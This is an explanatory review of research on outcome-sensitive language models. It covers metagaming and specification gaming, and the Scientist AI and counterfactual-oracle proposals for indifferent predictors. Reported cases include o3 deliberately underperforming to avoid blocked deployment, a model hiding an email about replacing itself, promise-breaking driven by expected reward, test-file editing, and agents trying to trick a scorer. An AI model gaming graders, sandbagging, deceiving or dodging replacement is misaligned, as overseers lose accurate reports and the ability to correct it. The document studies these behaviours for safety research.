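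The two kinds of training also overlap in practice. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes the Self-Taught Reasoner method, in which software samples responses from the model, discards those that earned no reward and fine-tunes the model on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. The selection acts as a reward, as it did with the drafts that users picked. If a person still writes the second token, three rounds of this method raise the probability of B from 0.40 to 0.73, then 0.91, then 0.98.

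### Which outcomes does the reward depend on?

A model's output can affect its reward through at least three kinds of outcome: the model's own later context, a grader's verdict, and events in the wider world.

Reinforcement learning on long responses nearly always rewards a model for improving its own later context. For example, a model that writes down a useful intermediate step in a maths problem is more likely to reach the right answer. When a fixed program checks the answer, the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the solution. Marks and colleagues found something like this sensitivity in a coin-flip experiment, where a post-trained model favoured the result that led to a task it preferred. Its base model didn't favour that result, but the comparison doesn't show which stage of post-training made the difference.

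Reinforcement fine-tuning can reward a model for influencing the grader instead of doing the task. For example, a human rater may believe a confident wrong answer, and a coding agent may be able to edit the tests its program has to pass.

Rewards can also depend on people outside the training system. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* notes that when a model talks with a user, the next state of the conversation depends on how the user responds. If the reward comes after that response, training rewards the model for changing what the user does. The reward still doesn't depend on anything that happens after scoring. For example, a sales assistant rewarded for each purchase gets the same reward whether or not customers regret the purchase a month later.

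Rewarding a model for one of these need not make it sensitive to the others. A model trained only on maths problems with an automatic checker could become very good at setting up its own next step and still give undistorted probabilities for pyrite and hematite. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model that learns to choose outputs for their effects in one setting also does so in others.

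### Do post-trained models recognise their own text?

A model that benefits from planning its later text might also benefit from distinguishing its own text from other text. Asvin G. and Lindsey argue that a pretrained model has no incentive to make this distinction, and that post-training may turn it from a simulator of characters into a model that *enacts* one, treating its outputs as actions that will shape its own inputs. They looked for evidence of this change in the entropy of post-trained models' next-token probabilities, which is low when one token has almost all the probability.

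Entropy was three to four times lower on text a model had written itself than on other text, across several model families and sizes. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text.

That comparison is confounded, because web text covers different subjects and lacks the chat format. In a better controlled test, five chat models answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had the lowest average entropy on its own answers. One model writing blander prose can't explain this, because all five would then have had the lowest entropy on that model's answers. The result held when the researchers told every model to write as a pirate or a scientist, although entropy was lowest when a model read text from its default assistant character.

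The difference between a model's own text and other models' text grew with model size, from roughly zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. These differences are much smaller than the one between chat answers and web text, but they are probably better evidence of self-recognition.

OLMo-3 is an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. Asvin G. and Lindsey used the 32-billion-parameter version to see when in training the effect appears.

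| Training so far | Model's own text in the assistant's turn | Model's own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Same entropy as other models' text | Same entropy as other models' text |
| Plus supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| Plus preference training | Lower | Lower |
| Plus reinforcement learning | Gap widens a little | Gap widens more |

Surprisingly, self-recognition appeared before any reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning later strengthened it. The supervised and preference stages trained on responses that already existed, so no update depended on text the model had just sampled. This complicates the idea that models learn to recognise their own text because on-policy reward makes it useful.

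Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that how people selected the data may matter more, or the fact that post-training adjusts only the assistant's words and not the user's. They also describe a possible chain reaction in which training makes the model more confident when it writes as the assistant, so its text contains fewer surprising tokens, which makes it more confident still. Even base models become more certain after a run of unsurprising tokens.

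To test part of this explanation, they added single tokens of varying likelihood to a fixed context and measured how the entropy $H$ changed. With $S$ for the surprise of the added token, the relationship was roughly

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta .$$

The slope $a$ was similar in base and chat models. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat format, where entropy fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as the model expected. Artificially strengthening the internal representation of surprise raised the model's entropy, so that representation helps cause the effect.

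Some of the chat model's certainty comes from planning what it will say. Given a prompt such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", it chose the same food far more consistently than the base model. When the researchers started its answer with a different topic, its entropy rose for the rest of the answer. The base model's entropy fell, perhaps because the opening narrowed down what the text was about.

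When told in the prompt that someone else would start its answer half the time, the chat model could often report that this had happened. It seems to judge this by comparing the answer with a stored intention. When the researchers replaced its stored information about the question with information that matched the inserted opening, it stopped reporting an insertion in nearly every case. The part of the change related to surprise had no effect on these reports, so the reports and the model's lower entropy depend on different mechanisms.

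None of this measures a preference about outcomes. If reinforcement learning raises the probability of B to 0.99 in the two-token example, the entropy of the first token falls from 0.67 to 0.06 nats. An ordinary calibrated predictor pretrained on a corpus in which 99 per cent of documents start with B would have the same entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey also cite work in which common reinforcement-learning algorithms reduced entropy even when the rewards were random.

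Self-recognition could still matter as part of other abilities. A model must be able to identify its own words before it can treat them as choices rather than evidence, the distinction Ortega and colleagues wanted. The study doesn't test whether post-trained models do this. It also used simple prompts and models well behind the frontier, so it provides little evidence about agents whose context constantly alternates between their own text, files and tool output.

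### What if the reward is for predicting fixed text?

Reinforcement learning does not always reward a model for changing what it will have to predict. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, have a model read the beginning of a document, write out some reasoning $c$, and then guess what comes next. For a guess $y$ of a single token, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{(c,y) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})}\big[\mathbf{1}[y = x_t]\big],$$

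where the reward $\mathbf{1}[y = x_t]$ is 1 if the guess matches the document and 0 otherwise. The model samples the reasoning, but the document and the right answer come from a fixed corpus.

This training rewards the model for writing reasoning that leads it to a better guess, so the model learns to choose tokens for their effect on its own later context. But the guess is never added to the document. The next problem starts from the real text, so the model cannot make it easier.

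In the two-token corpus, a model trained this way should always guess A for the first token. It would be right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent if it sampled its guesses at the true frequencies. It would not favour B, even though the second token is trivial to predict after B. The reward damages the model's calibration but does not train it to steer towards text that is easier to predict.

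*RLP* (2025) avoids the damage to calibration by rewarding reasoning according to how much it raises the log-probability of the true next token. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses a whole sentence as the target, and first fine-tunes the model to follow instructions so it can attempt the task. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) describes such methods as turning next-token prediction on static corpora into a pseudo-reward.

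Dong and colleagues started from a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and used 4,428 competition maths problems and their solutions. Without reasoning, the starting model predicted the next token correctly 41.6 per cent of the time on relatively easy tokens and 20.4 per cent on hard ones. After the new training, it reached 45.1 and 23.8 per cent with reasoning. The starting model had already been post-trained, so the experiment can't show what a model would be like if it had learned only from rewards for predicting fixed text.

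They argue that matching the corpus directly minimises the risk of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. This is plausible, because a model earns a high reward from this grader by predicting the document correctly. However, the model may learn a general habit of working out what a grader rewards, and that habit could matter more if later training uses a grader the model can exploit.

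*Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) moves further from fixed text by having a student model write its own continuations from selected points in a document, which a teacher model scores at every step. The student's output therefore determines which contexts it faces next. If training credits an early token with the scores of later ones, the student could gain by avoiding a token after which it imitates the teacher poorly. If each token gets credit only for its own score, that incentive disappears. Two methods with the same teacher and the same text could therefore differ in whether they reward the student for steering its own context.

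### Models that act on their grader

Most reinforcement learning today rewards success at tasks, and this seems to make models more willing to exploit flaws in the measure of success. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its users or developers did not intend. The rate of such behaviour rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent. On average, it rose by 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

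Some of these settings come close to testing outcome sensitivity directly. In one, the model decides which emails a user should read, and one email suggests replacing the user's assistant. The researchers compare how often the model hides this email when the assistant is the model itself and when it is a separate Slack assistant. The two versions differ only in the email's potential consequences for the model. In another setting, the model is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its service, and the researchers check whether it omits the link more often for angry customers.

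The comparison has weaknesses. The models without reasoning training sometimes failed the more complicated tasks before they could cheat. The OLMo pair, which had the smallest increase, also differed in preference training, and its earlier model had learned from other models' reasoning. A model could also game tasks more often because it has learned tricks, without representing a grader.

In a March 2026 post, OpenAI researchers reported more direct signs of such a representation in the company's o3 model. During reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training, references to rewards, hidden tests and monitors that the task had not mentioned became more common in the model's written reasoning. The researchers call this *metagaming*. On alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although training included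 no alignment tasks. Metagaming also rose on a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning did not explain the increase.

In one test, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. Over training, it reasoned about being evaluated much more often in this version of the test, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment. The final o3 deliberately underperformed or otherwise misbehaved in 10.8 per cent of samples, up from 1.7 per cent at the end of the capabilities stage. OpenAI thinks the consequences for deployment were at least part of the reason. This is some of the better evidence that a trained model can respond to an outcome beyond its score, although the model may have been playing the role of an AI that fears restrictions.

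Reasoning about graders didn't reliably change the model's actions. In a test about hiding power-seeking answers from a safety board, it reasoned more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare during this part of training.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about a grader cause its behaviour by changing those beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. In the other set, these preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show an AI obeying the grader, so the model can't simply copy that behaviour.

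The conflict matters because a model given only the grader's preferences might infer that users share them. In an early version without the conflict, models trained to please one party followed the preferences of any party the documents described. With the conflict, the method usually identified which party each model had learned to please.

They applied it to four copies of o3 saved during the capabilities training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users, leadership or European law grew from the earliest copy to the latest. Its choices between the other parties changed much less. If the model had only become better at absorbing new documents, all the comparisons would probably have changed.

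The change also affected honesty. In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish its task.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it expected would earn a reward. A similar gap appeared in a test about falsifying a company's reports. This is a fairly clear case of outcome sensitivity as defined for pyrite and hematite, with the grader's approval as the outcome. However, the result comes from a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues say the increase was uncertain in some of the coding tests. The copies also had no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that people used.

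The evidence about other models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that when researchers suppressed a representation of graders inside Claude Fable 5, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes what METR and Redwood Research found about OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They found that the agents had spent days trying to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats.

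### Does reward create a wish for reward?

A model can earn high rewards without having reward as a goal, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, citing Turner (2022). Reward multiplies each gradient update, but the network doesn't need to receive it as input or represent where it comes from. In the two-token example, training strengthens whatever computation led to B, and several different computations could have led to it.

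Three networks that always choose B would earn the same reward in training. One has a habit of starting with B, one chooses whatever leads to x, and one chooses whatever it believes the grader rewards. They come apart only if something changes after training and the network learns about the change:

| Change after training | Habit of choosing B | Aim of reaching x | Aim of pleasing the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
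| None | B | B | B |
| x now always follows A and never follows B | B | A | A |
| The grader now rewards w, which only A can lead to | B | B | A |

The experiments with contrasting documents resemble the last row because they keep the task the same and change only what the grader is supposed to reward. The late copy of o3 adjusted its behaviour, which a fixed habit would not explain.

The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that much of what goes wrong in ordinary use nevertheless comes from habits, which it calls "reward-instilled reflexes" and distinguishes from "flexible reward-pursuit". A typical reflex is to exaggerate how well a task went. The poster says it is easy to get Claude Opus to understand that a user dislikes this, but almost impossible to get it to stop. A model trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless judge into thinking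 the user was pleased, should stop once it understands this.

The post also argues that a model that always pursued reward would be far less useful than current models, because it would waste much effort on strategies that worked in training but obviously can't work elsewhere.

One of the researchers who studied metagaming replied that evidence across models increasingly contradicts this view, and that reward hacking is fairly common in everyday coding. The poster answered that they already accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and had cited the experiments by Højmark and colleagues in the post. They were claiming that this adaptation depends on context and appears in only part of ordinary use. The researcher thought this was a much weaker claim than the post had seemed to make. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular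 settings rather than a permanent trait.

Another commenter suggested that the difference may depend on how easy the grader is to predict. If a model can predict that its reward depends on a few tests, it does best by aiming to pass those tests. If the grading criteria are complicated and the prompts look like real work, the grader is hard to predict, and the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user asked. The same training run could then produce reward-seeking in some kinds of task and habits in others.

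The reflex explanation is weakest for models that learned to cheat in one way and then responded to graders in another. Redwood Research trained versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, with rewards for passing coding tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then gave the models documents about which of two equivalent ways of writing a list the grader preferred. The documents did not mention test files, so a narrow habit of editing those files should not have affected the result.

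Rewarding the same kind of cheating produced much more general reward-seeking in gpt-oss-120b than in Kimi K2.5. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly.

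## Can training be designed to keep a predictor indifferent?

Once people act on a predictor's answers, developers can no longer rely on a fixed corpus to keep training from rewarding influence. They could instead score only the answers that nobody reads, or make predictors compete so that none gains from the effects of its forecasts. Scientist AI, a more ambitious proposal, would train a predictor that never acquires preferences about outcomes. There are good arguments that these methods would stop training from rewarding influence, but the experiments so far involve only toy networks.

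### Scoring the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual Oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed earns a reward only if a random draw erases its answer, in which case an automatic system scores the answer and nobody reads it. Suppose the question is what profit a company will make next year. If $F$ is the profit, $o$ the answer and $E$ an erasure, then

$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E),$$

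because an answer that nobody reads can't change the profit. The draw has to be unpredictable. An Oracle that could tell no erasure was coming would expect zero reward whatever it answered, and would have no reason to be accurate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If investors saw a company's forecast, it earned 70 per cent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 20 gets a forecast of 20, but publishing that forecast raises its profit to 26. A forecast of 35 would have come true.

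The main drawback of the design is that its answers describe a world in which nobody read them. Readers could try to correct for this, but they would need to know how people respond to forecasts, which may be the hardest part of the question. The drawback matters little for questions like the date of an eclipse but a lot for warnings, whose purpose is to change what people do.

The Oracle also learns only from erased answers, so if one answer in 100 is erased, the other 99 provide no feedback. To score an erased answer about whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment anyway. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second Oracle the same question, because the first Oracle would then be predicting a world influenced by the second one's answer. Two companies with separate Oracles and separate random draws could easily make this mistake.

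Under this design, the Oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, but it could still gain by tampering with the automatic scorer. A participant in the forum discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* asks how anyone could secure the scorer and the containment against a superintelligence. In another discussion, *Oracle paper*, a commenter suggests that the Oracle might reason that if it gives a dangerous answer, similar Oracles probably gave one earlier, and one of them may be about to free it. Its answer would be evidence of this without causing it.

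*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the safest oracle would ignore both kinds of effect, but that nobody knows how to train for this. According to the post, counterfactual oracles are safer only to the degree that they produce consequence-blindness, which depends partly on how the trained model internally represents the world in which no one reads its output.

### Predictions for every possible response

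Hudson considers forecasts that people will read and use. These forecasts affect outcomes through what readers do in response, so a separate prediction for each response can be accurate whichever response readers choose. For example, a hospital could ask for a patient's risk of death with extra care and without it.

But the forecaster can now influence the choice. In Hudson's intensive care example, extra care reduces the risk from 90 to 20 per cent. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the hospital gives the care and the expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If it claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90 per cent, the hospital withholds the care, so nobody discovers the lie, and the accurate forecast of 90 per cent without extra care has an expected penalty of only 0.09. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that, with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that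 treats all outcomes alike can ensure that the decision-maker always takes the best action.

Hudson's solution is to score two forecasters against each other:

$$S_1 = s(p_{1,a}, q_a) - s(p_{2,a}, q_a),$$

where $a$ is the chosen action, $q_a$ the true probabilities under that action, $p_{1,a}$ and $p_{2,a}$ the two forecasts, and $s$ a proper scoring rule. The second forecaster's score is the negative of this, so the game is *zero-sum*. Choosing an action with a predictable outcome makes accuracy easier for both forecasters, so neither gains an advantage from it.

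The hospital believes the more favourable forecast for each action, then picks the action that looks best. Suppose both forecasters claim that extra care would raise the risk to 95 per cent. The hospital withholds it, both correctly predict a 90 per cent risk without it, and both score zero. If one forecaster instead reported the true risk with extra care, 20 per cent, the hospital would give the care and that forecaster would beat its rival by an expected 0.56. A forecaster that exaggerated the benefits of a bad action could get the hospital to choose it, but would then lose to an honest rival.

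Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters who know the true probabilities, the decision-maker picks the best action in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report, and that all the forecasters are honest about that action. They have no reason to lie about actions not taken, but small lies may go unpenalized. The decision-maker can reward honesty about some of these actions by occasionally choosing one at random, and can exclude any that would be catastrophic. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can work, and concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

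The experiments used the toy setting with eight actions in which an ordinary network learned to manipulate a simulated user. In one version, the network competed against a frozen copy that gave identical forecasts. In the other, two slightly different forecasts from the same network competed, produced by *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network. Both versions made the forecasts more accurate across all actions, and the user kept benefiting from further training. In networks that had already learned to manipulate, the frozen-copy version worked about as well as cutting the gradient through the user's choice, and the dropout version worked faster and better.

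The theorem assumes that the forecasters have the same information and are trying only to maximise their scores. Two forecasters that shared some other goal could give the same false forecast about an action. The hospital would then avoid that action, and each forecaster would score zero, as it would have for an honest forecast. So the scheme keeps forecasters from raising their scores by influencing the hospital's decision, but it doesn't stop them from influencing it for other reasons.

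### Recording who said what

Scientist AI is meant to address this problem by making a predictor unlikely to have goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents, and the 2026 paper on disinterested predictors by Bengio and colleagues gives the formal safety case. The 2026 paper contrasts this approach with earlier work on Oracles, which tried to contain a superintelligence that was already fully formed.

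They expect ordinary pretraining to instil drives because a network that learns to continue text as its writer would gets a lot of practice at serving the writer's goals. The network may take on those goals without anyone specifying them, which they call *implicit agency*. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, argues that later training to please users makes this worse because it teaches models to "care" about the consequences of their outputs. Evidence from base models supports the claim that these models imitate people with goals, but it doesn't show that the goals persist when the models aren't imitating those people.

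The proposed remedy, *contextualization*, turns training text into statements that are true or false. Most of these statements are *communication acts*, which record who made a claim, where and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards becomes a record that this claim appeared on the society's website in 2025. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter the dataset as plain facts. The Predictor, the central component of Scientist AI, then learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the whole dataset.

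Suppose half of all valves of a certain type are safe, and manufacturers' brochures describe 95 per cent of the safe valves and 60 per cent of the unsafe ones as safe. An ordinary language model continuing a brochure should give "safe" a probability of 0.775. The Predictor, given the record that a brochure called the valve safe, should give a probability of about 0.61 that it really is, which is the probability a guardrail needs.

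The dataset seldom records directly whether a claim is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore add an *Explainer*, a model that proposes unobserved facts that might account for a record. These must always include whether the claim is true. The Predictor assigns probabilities to the proposed facts, and training adjusts the Predictor according to how well those facts explain the data. A single fact, such as that a drug works, can explain thousands of papers and patients' reports, so Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour such facts over a separate account of each speaker. This seems likely in medicine but less certain in politics, where people often repeat a claim for reasons unrelated to its truth. Bengio and colleagues say developers would have to test this assumption.

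The Predictor still has knowledge of human goals after contextualization, because it has to explain things like why a blackmailer writes a threatening letter. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary next-token probabilities could, in principle, be recovered from a good Predictor. An operator who used those probabilities to generate text would presumably bring back the simulated characters.

### What consequence-invariance forbids

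The target of training is the *Bayesian posterior*, $P_n$, which gives the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions (the *prior*) and a fixed dataset of $n$ records. The rule of consequence-invariance forbids favouring a predictor because of what its answers cause, even to prevent harm. A company would break this rule if it withdrew a predictor after an accident and trained replacements until one caused no accidents. It could still include a record of the accident in the next dataset as something for the predictor to explain.

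Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. Let $\sigma$ be any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin. Applying the same relabelling to the questions a predictor $Q$ answers gives another predictor, $\sigma Q$. Training is consequence-invariant if

$$T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = T(Q \to Q'),$$

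where $T(Q \to Q')$ is the probability that one training step turns predictor $Q$ into predictor $Q'$. Training that favoured heads would break this rule, because it would treat a predictor that made heads more likely differently from its mirror image.

One of their examples shows why accuracy alone doesn't make a predictor indifferent. A marker moves along a line one step at a time. If the published forecast gives a step to the right any probability from 0.25 to 0.75, that becomes the true probability. A predictor could steer the marker towards +10 by forecasting 0.75 whenever the marker was below +10 and 0.25 whenever it was above, and all its forecasts would be accurate.

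Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged. An invariant predictor that gives 0.75 at +5 must therefore give 0.25 at −5, so it can't steer towards +10 from both places. But it can steer towards 0 by giving 0.25 at +5 and 0.75 at −5, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on what symmetries a situation has, and many outcomes people care about, such as who controls a company, have no obvious mirror image. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat and leave it for later work.

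They prove that the exact posterior is invariant, but a network that hasn't reached it may err more in one direction than another, so they require only the training to be invariant. They admit that even this is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and that exactly how the mathematical rule relates to the one in words is still an open question.

### Treating published answers as interventions

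The Predictor also has to forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats a published answer as an intervention in the sense that Ortega and colleagues used, which can change the future but is not evidence about the past. In the petrol example, the relevant query is

$$Q(\text{shortage} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{announce } p)) = 0.2 + 0.6p .$$

Training must not pass gradients from these effects back through the announced number, so that the Predictor learns how drivers respond without getting credit for moving them towards a more predictable outcome.

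Separate code, the *scaffold*, decides what to publish. It searches for a fixed point, which is 0.5 here. If there are several, as with the bank run forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, it chooses one by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as picking the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. This rule has to come from outside the predictor, because an indifferent predictor doesn't favor the calm forecast.

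If no fixed point exists, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could publish the number closest to being a fixed point. In the town that sends extra petrol tankers when the forecast is at least 0.5, a forecast just under 0.5 is off by about 0.3, because the true probability is then 0.8. The best forecast that brings the tankers, 0.5, is off by 0.4. A scaffold that chose only by closeness would therefore publish the lower forecast, and the stations would run dry on 80 per cent of weekends. Much the same problem arose in Hudson's hospital with a forecast of exactly 70 per cent, but here the predictor itself is indifferent.

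The scaffold also includes a guardrail that uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with releasing nothing. If the increase reaches a threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. This check wouldn't help the town, because the tankers also don't come when no forecast is released. Bengio and colleagues say the comparison assumes that withholding an answer is safe, and that other cases need separate analysis.

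### A bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training never rewards influence, it might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They prove that after any number of training steps,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \, R_{\text{shell}} .$$

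Both factors are defined by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialisation. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within any band.

The dangerous fraction in each band is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$ at the start and at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$ later, so the later average over all bands is also at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training raises the fraction at most a thousandfold, the risk is at most one in a million. If training could raise it a billionfold, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. The safety case therefore depends on the reasons for thinking both factors are small.

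For $R_{\text{shell}}$, they argue that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to let through 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors that were dangerous would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

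An appendix contains a similar argument from geometry. Suppose a predictor answers a billion questions, of which 10,000 matter for the harm. If its errors pointed in a random direction in the space of all its answers, the chance that those 10,000 questions accounted for at least twice their expected share of the squared error would be less than $10^{-838}$.

Real errors are unlikely to be this scattered, because the same parameters produce every answer. A single blind spot, perhaps for flattery that slowly isolates people from their friends, could cause all 10,000 mistakes about the chatbot. If one predictor in a million had that blind spot, at least one in a million would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues accept that their geometric argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

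$R_{\text{shell}}$ is also hard to measure. Randomly initialised networks almost never predict well, so sampling them reveals very little about the low-loss bands where training should end up. Whether dangerous predictors are rare in those bands depends on whether a typical good predictor is honest or deceptive, which is roughly what Byrnes and Hubinger disagreed about. The bound makes that disagreement precise but doesn't resolve it.

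Consequence-invariance is the main reason to expect a small $C_{\text{bad}}$. Without a signal about consequences, training can favour dangerous predictors only if they happen to share some feature that training does respond to. For instance, networks with good planning machinery might be both easier for gradient descent to reach and more likely to be dangerous. The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is plausible, but it doesn't quantify how strongly training could favour dangerous predictors in this way.

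Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether gradients and other quantities available to the optimiser can identify dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. Researchers could also train many predictors and search for dangerous ones within a narrow band of loss. This search could refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small if it found many, but it couldn't prove the claim even if it found none.

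Readers who doubt the limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$ can rely on a simpler result. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the posterior, so it will be safe in the long run if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. Whether the posterior is safe there also needs checking, because many small risks can add up. If each of 50 answers raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.1, and these increases were additive, the odds would grow about 148-fold, turning a risk of 1 in 10,000 into one of about 1.5 per cent. The posterior can also be mistaken. If nothing in the data suggests that a chemical is toxic, a guardrail that follows the posterior faithfully will allow answers that recommend it.

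### From requirements to a working system

Bengio and colleagues specify the conditions a Scientist AI must satisfy, but they give no complete algorithm and report no experiments. Developers would still need a reliable way to contextualize huge amounts of text and a practical training objective that leads to the posterior. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions. Its claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety seems premature, because the accuracy argument assumes enough data and computation, and nobody knows how much would be enough.

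A smaller experiment would fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized records and compare its honesty with that of ordinary models. Bengio and colleagues think this could provide useful evidence, but the real Predictor would not start from a pretrained language model.

Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Bengio compares the Predictor to a weather model that is indifferent to what the weather is. Weather models have an easier task because the weather doesn't respond to forecasts. People do respond to predictions about them, and records of their responses may enter a later training run. Each run would still be consequence-invariant, but feedback between runs could return if developers used those responses to decide which records to keep or which training method to use next. Bengio and colleagues require a neutral dataset and don't analyze deliberate manipulation of it.

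The 2026 paper doesn't yet appear to have a detailed published reply. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the earlier proposal, objects that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an AI agent to do it. The Predictor in the 2026 design only assigns probabilities to statements, so it wouldn't write such a plan by itself. But a scaffold that searched for the plan with the highest probability of success could easily find one that involves building an agent.

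The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting. A commenter replied that it could use assumptions, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The poster answered that a system limited to these would index human knowledge rather than do science. The 2026 design partly addresses this by letting the scaffold gather information, as long as training doesn't reward the Predictor for the effects of doing so. A system built this way may well learn more slowly than one trained directly on the results of its own actions, and companies might not accept the delay.

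The guarantee doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor, even though LawZero wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. The guarantee also excludes adversarial queries, which an agent may produce just by looking for a plan that the guardrail will accept. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 100,000, an agent that tries a million harmful plans will find about ten that pass. The Predictor's errors don't have to be coordinated for this to happen, because the agent's search finds them.
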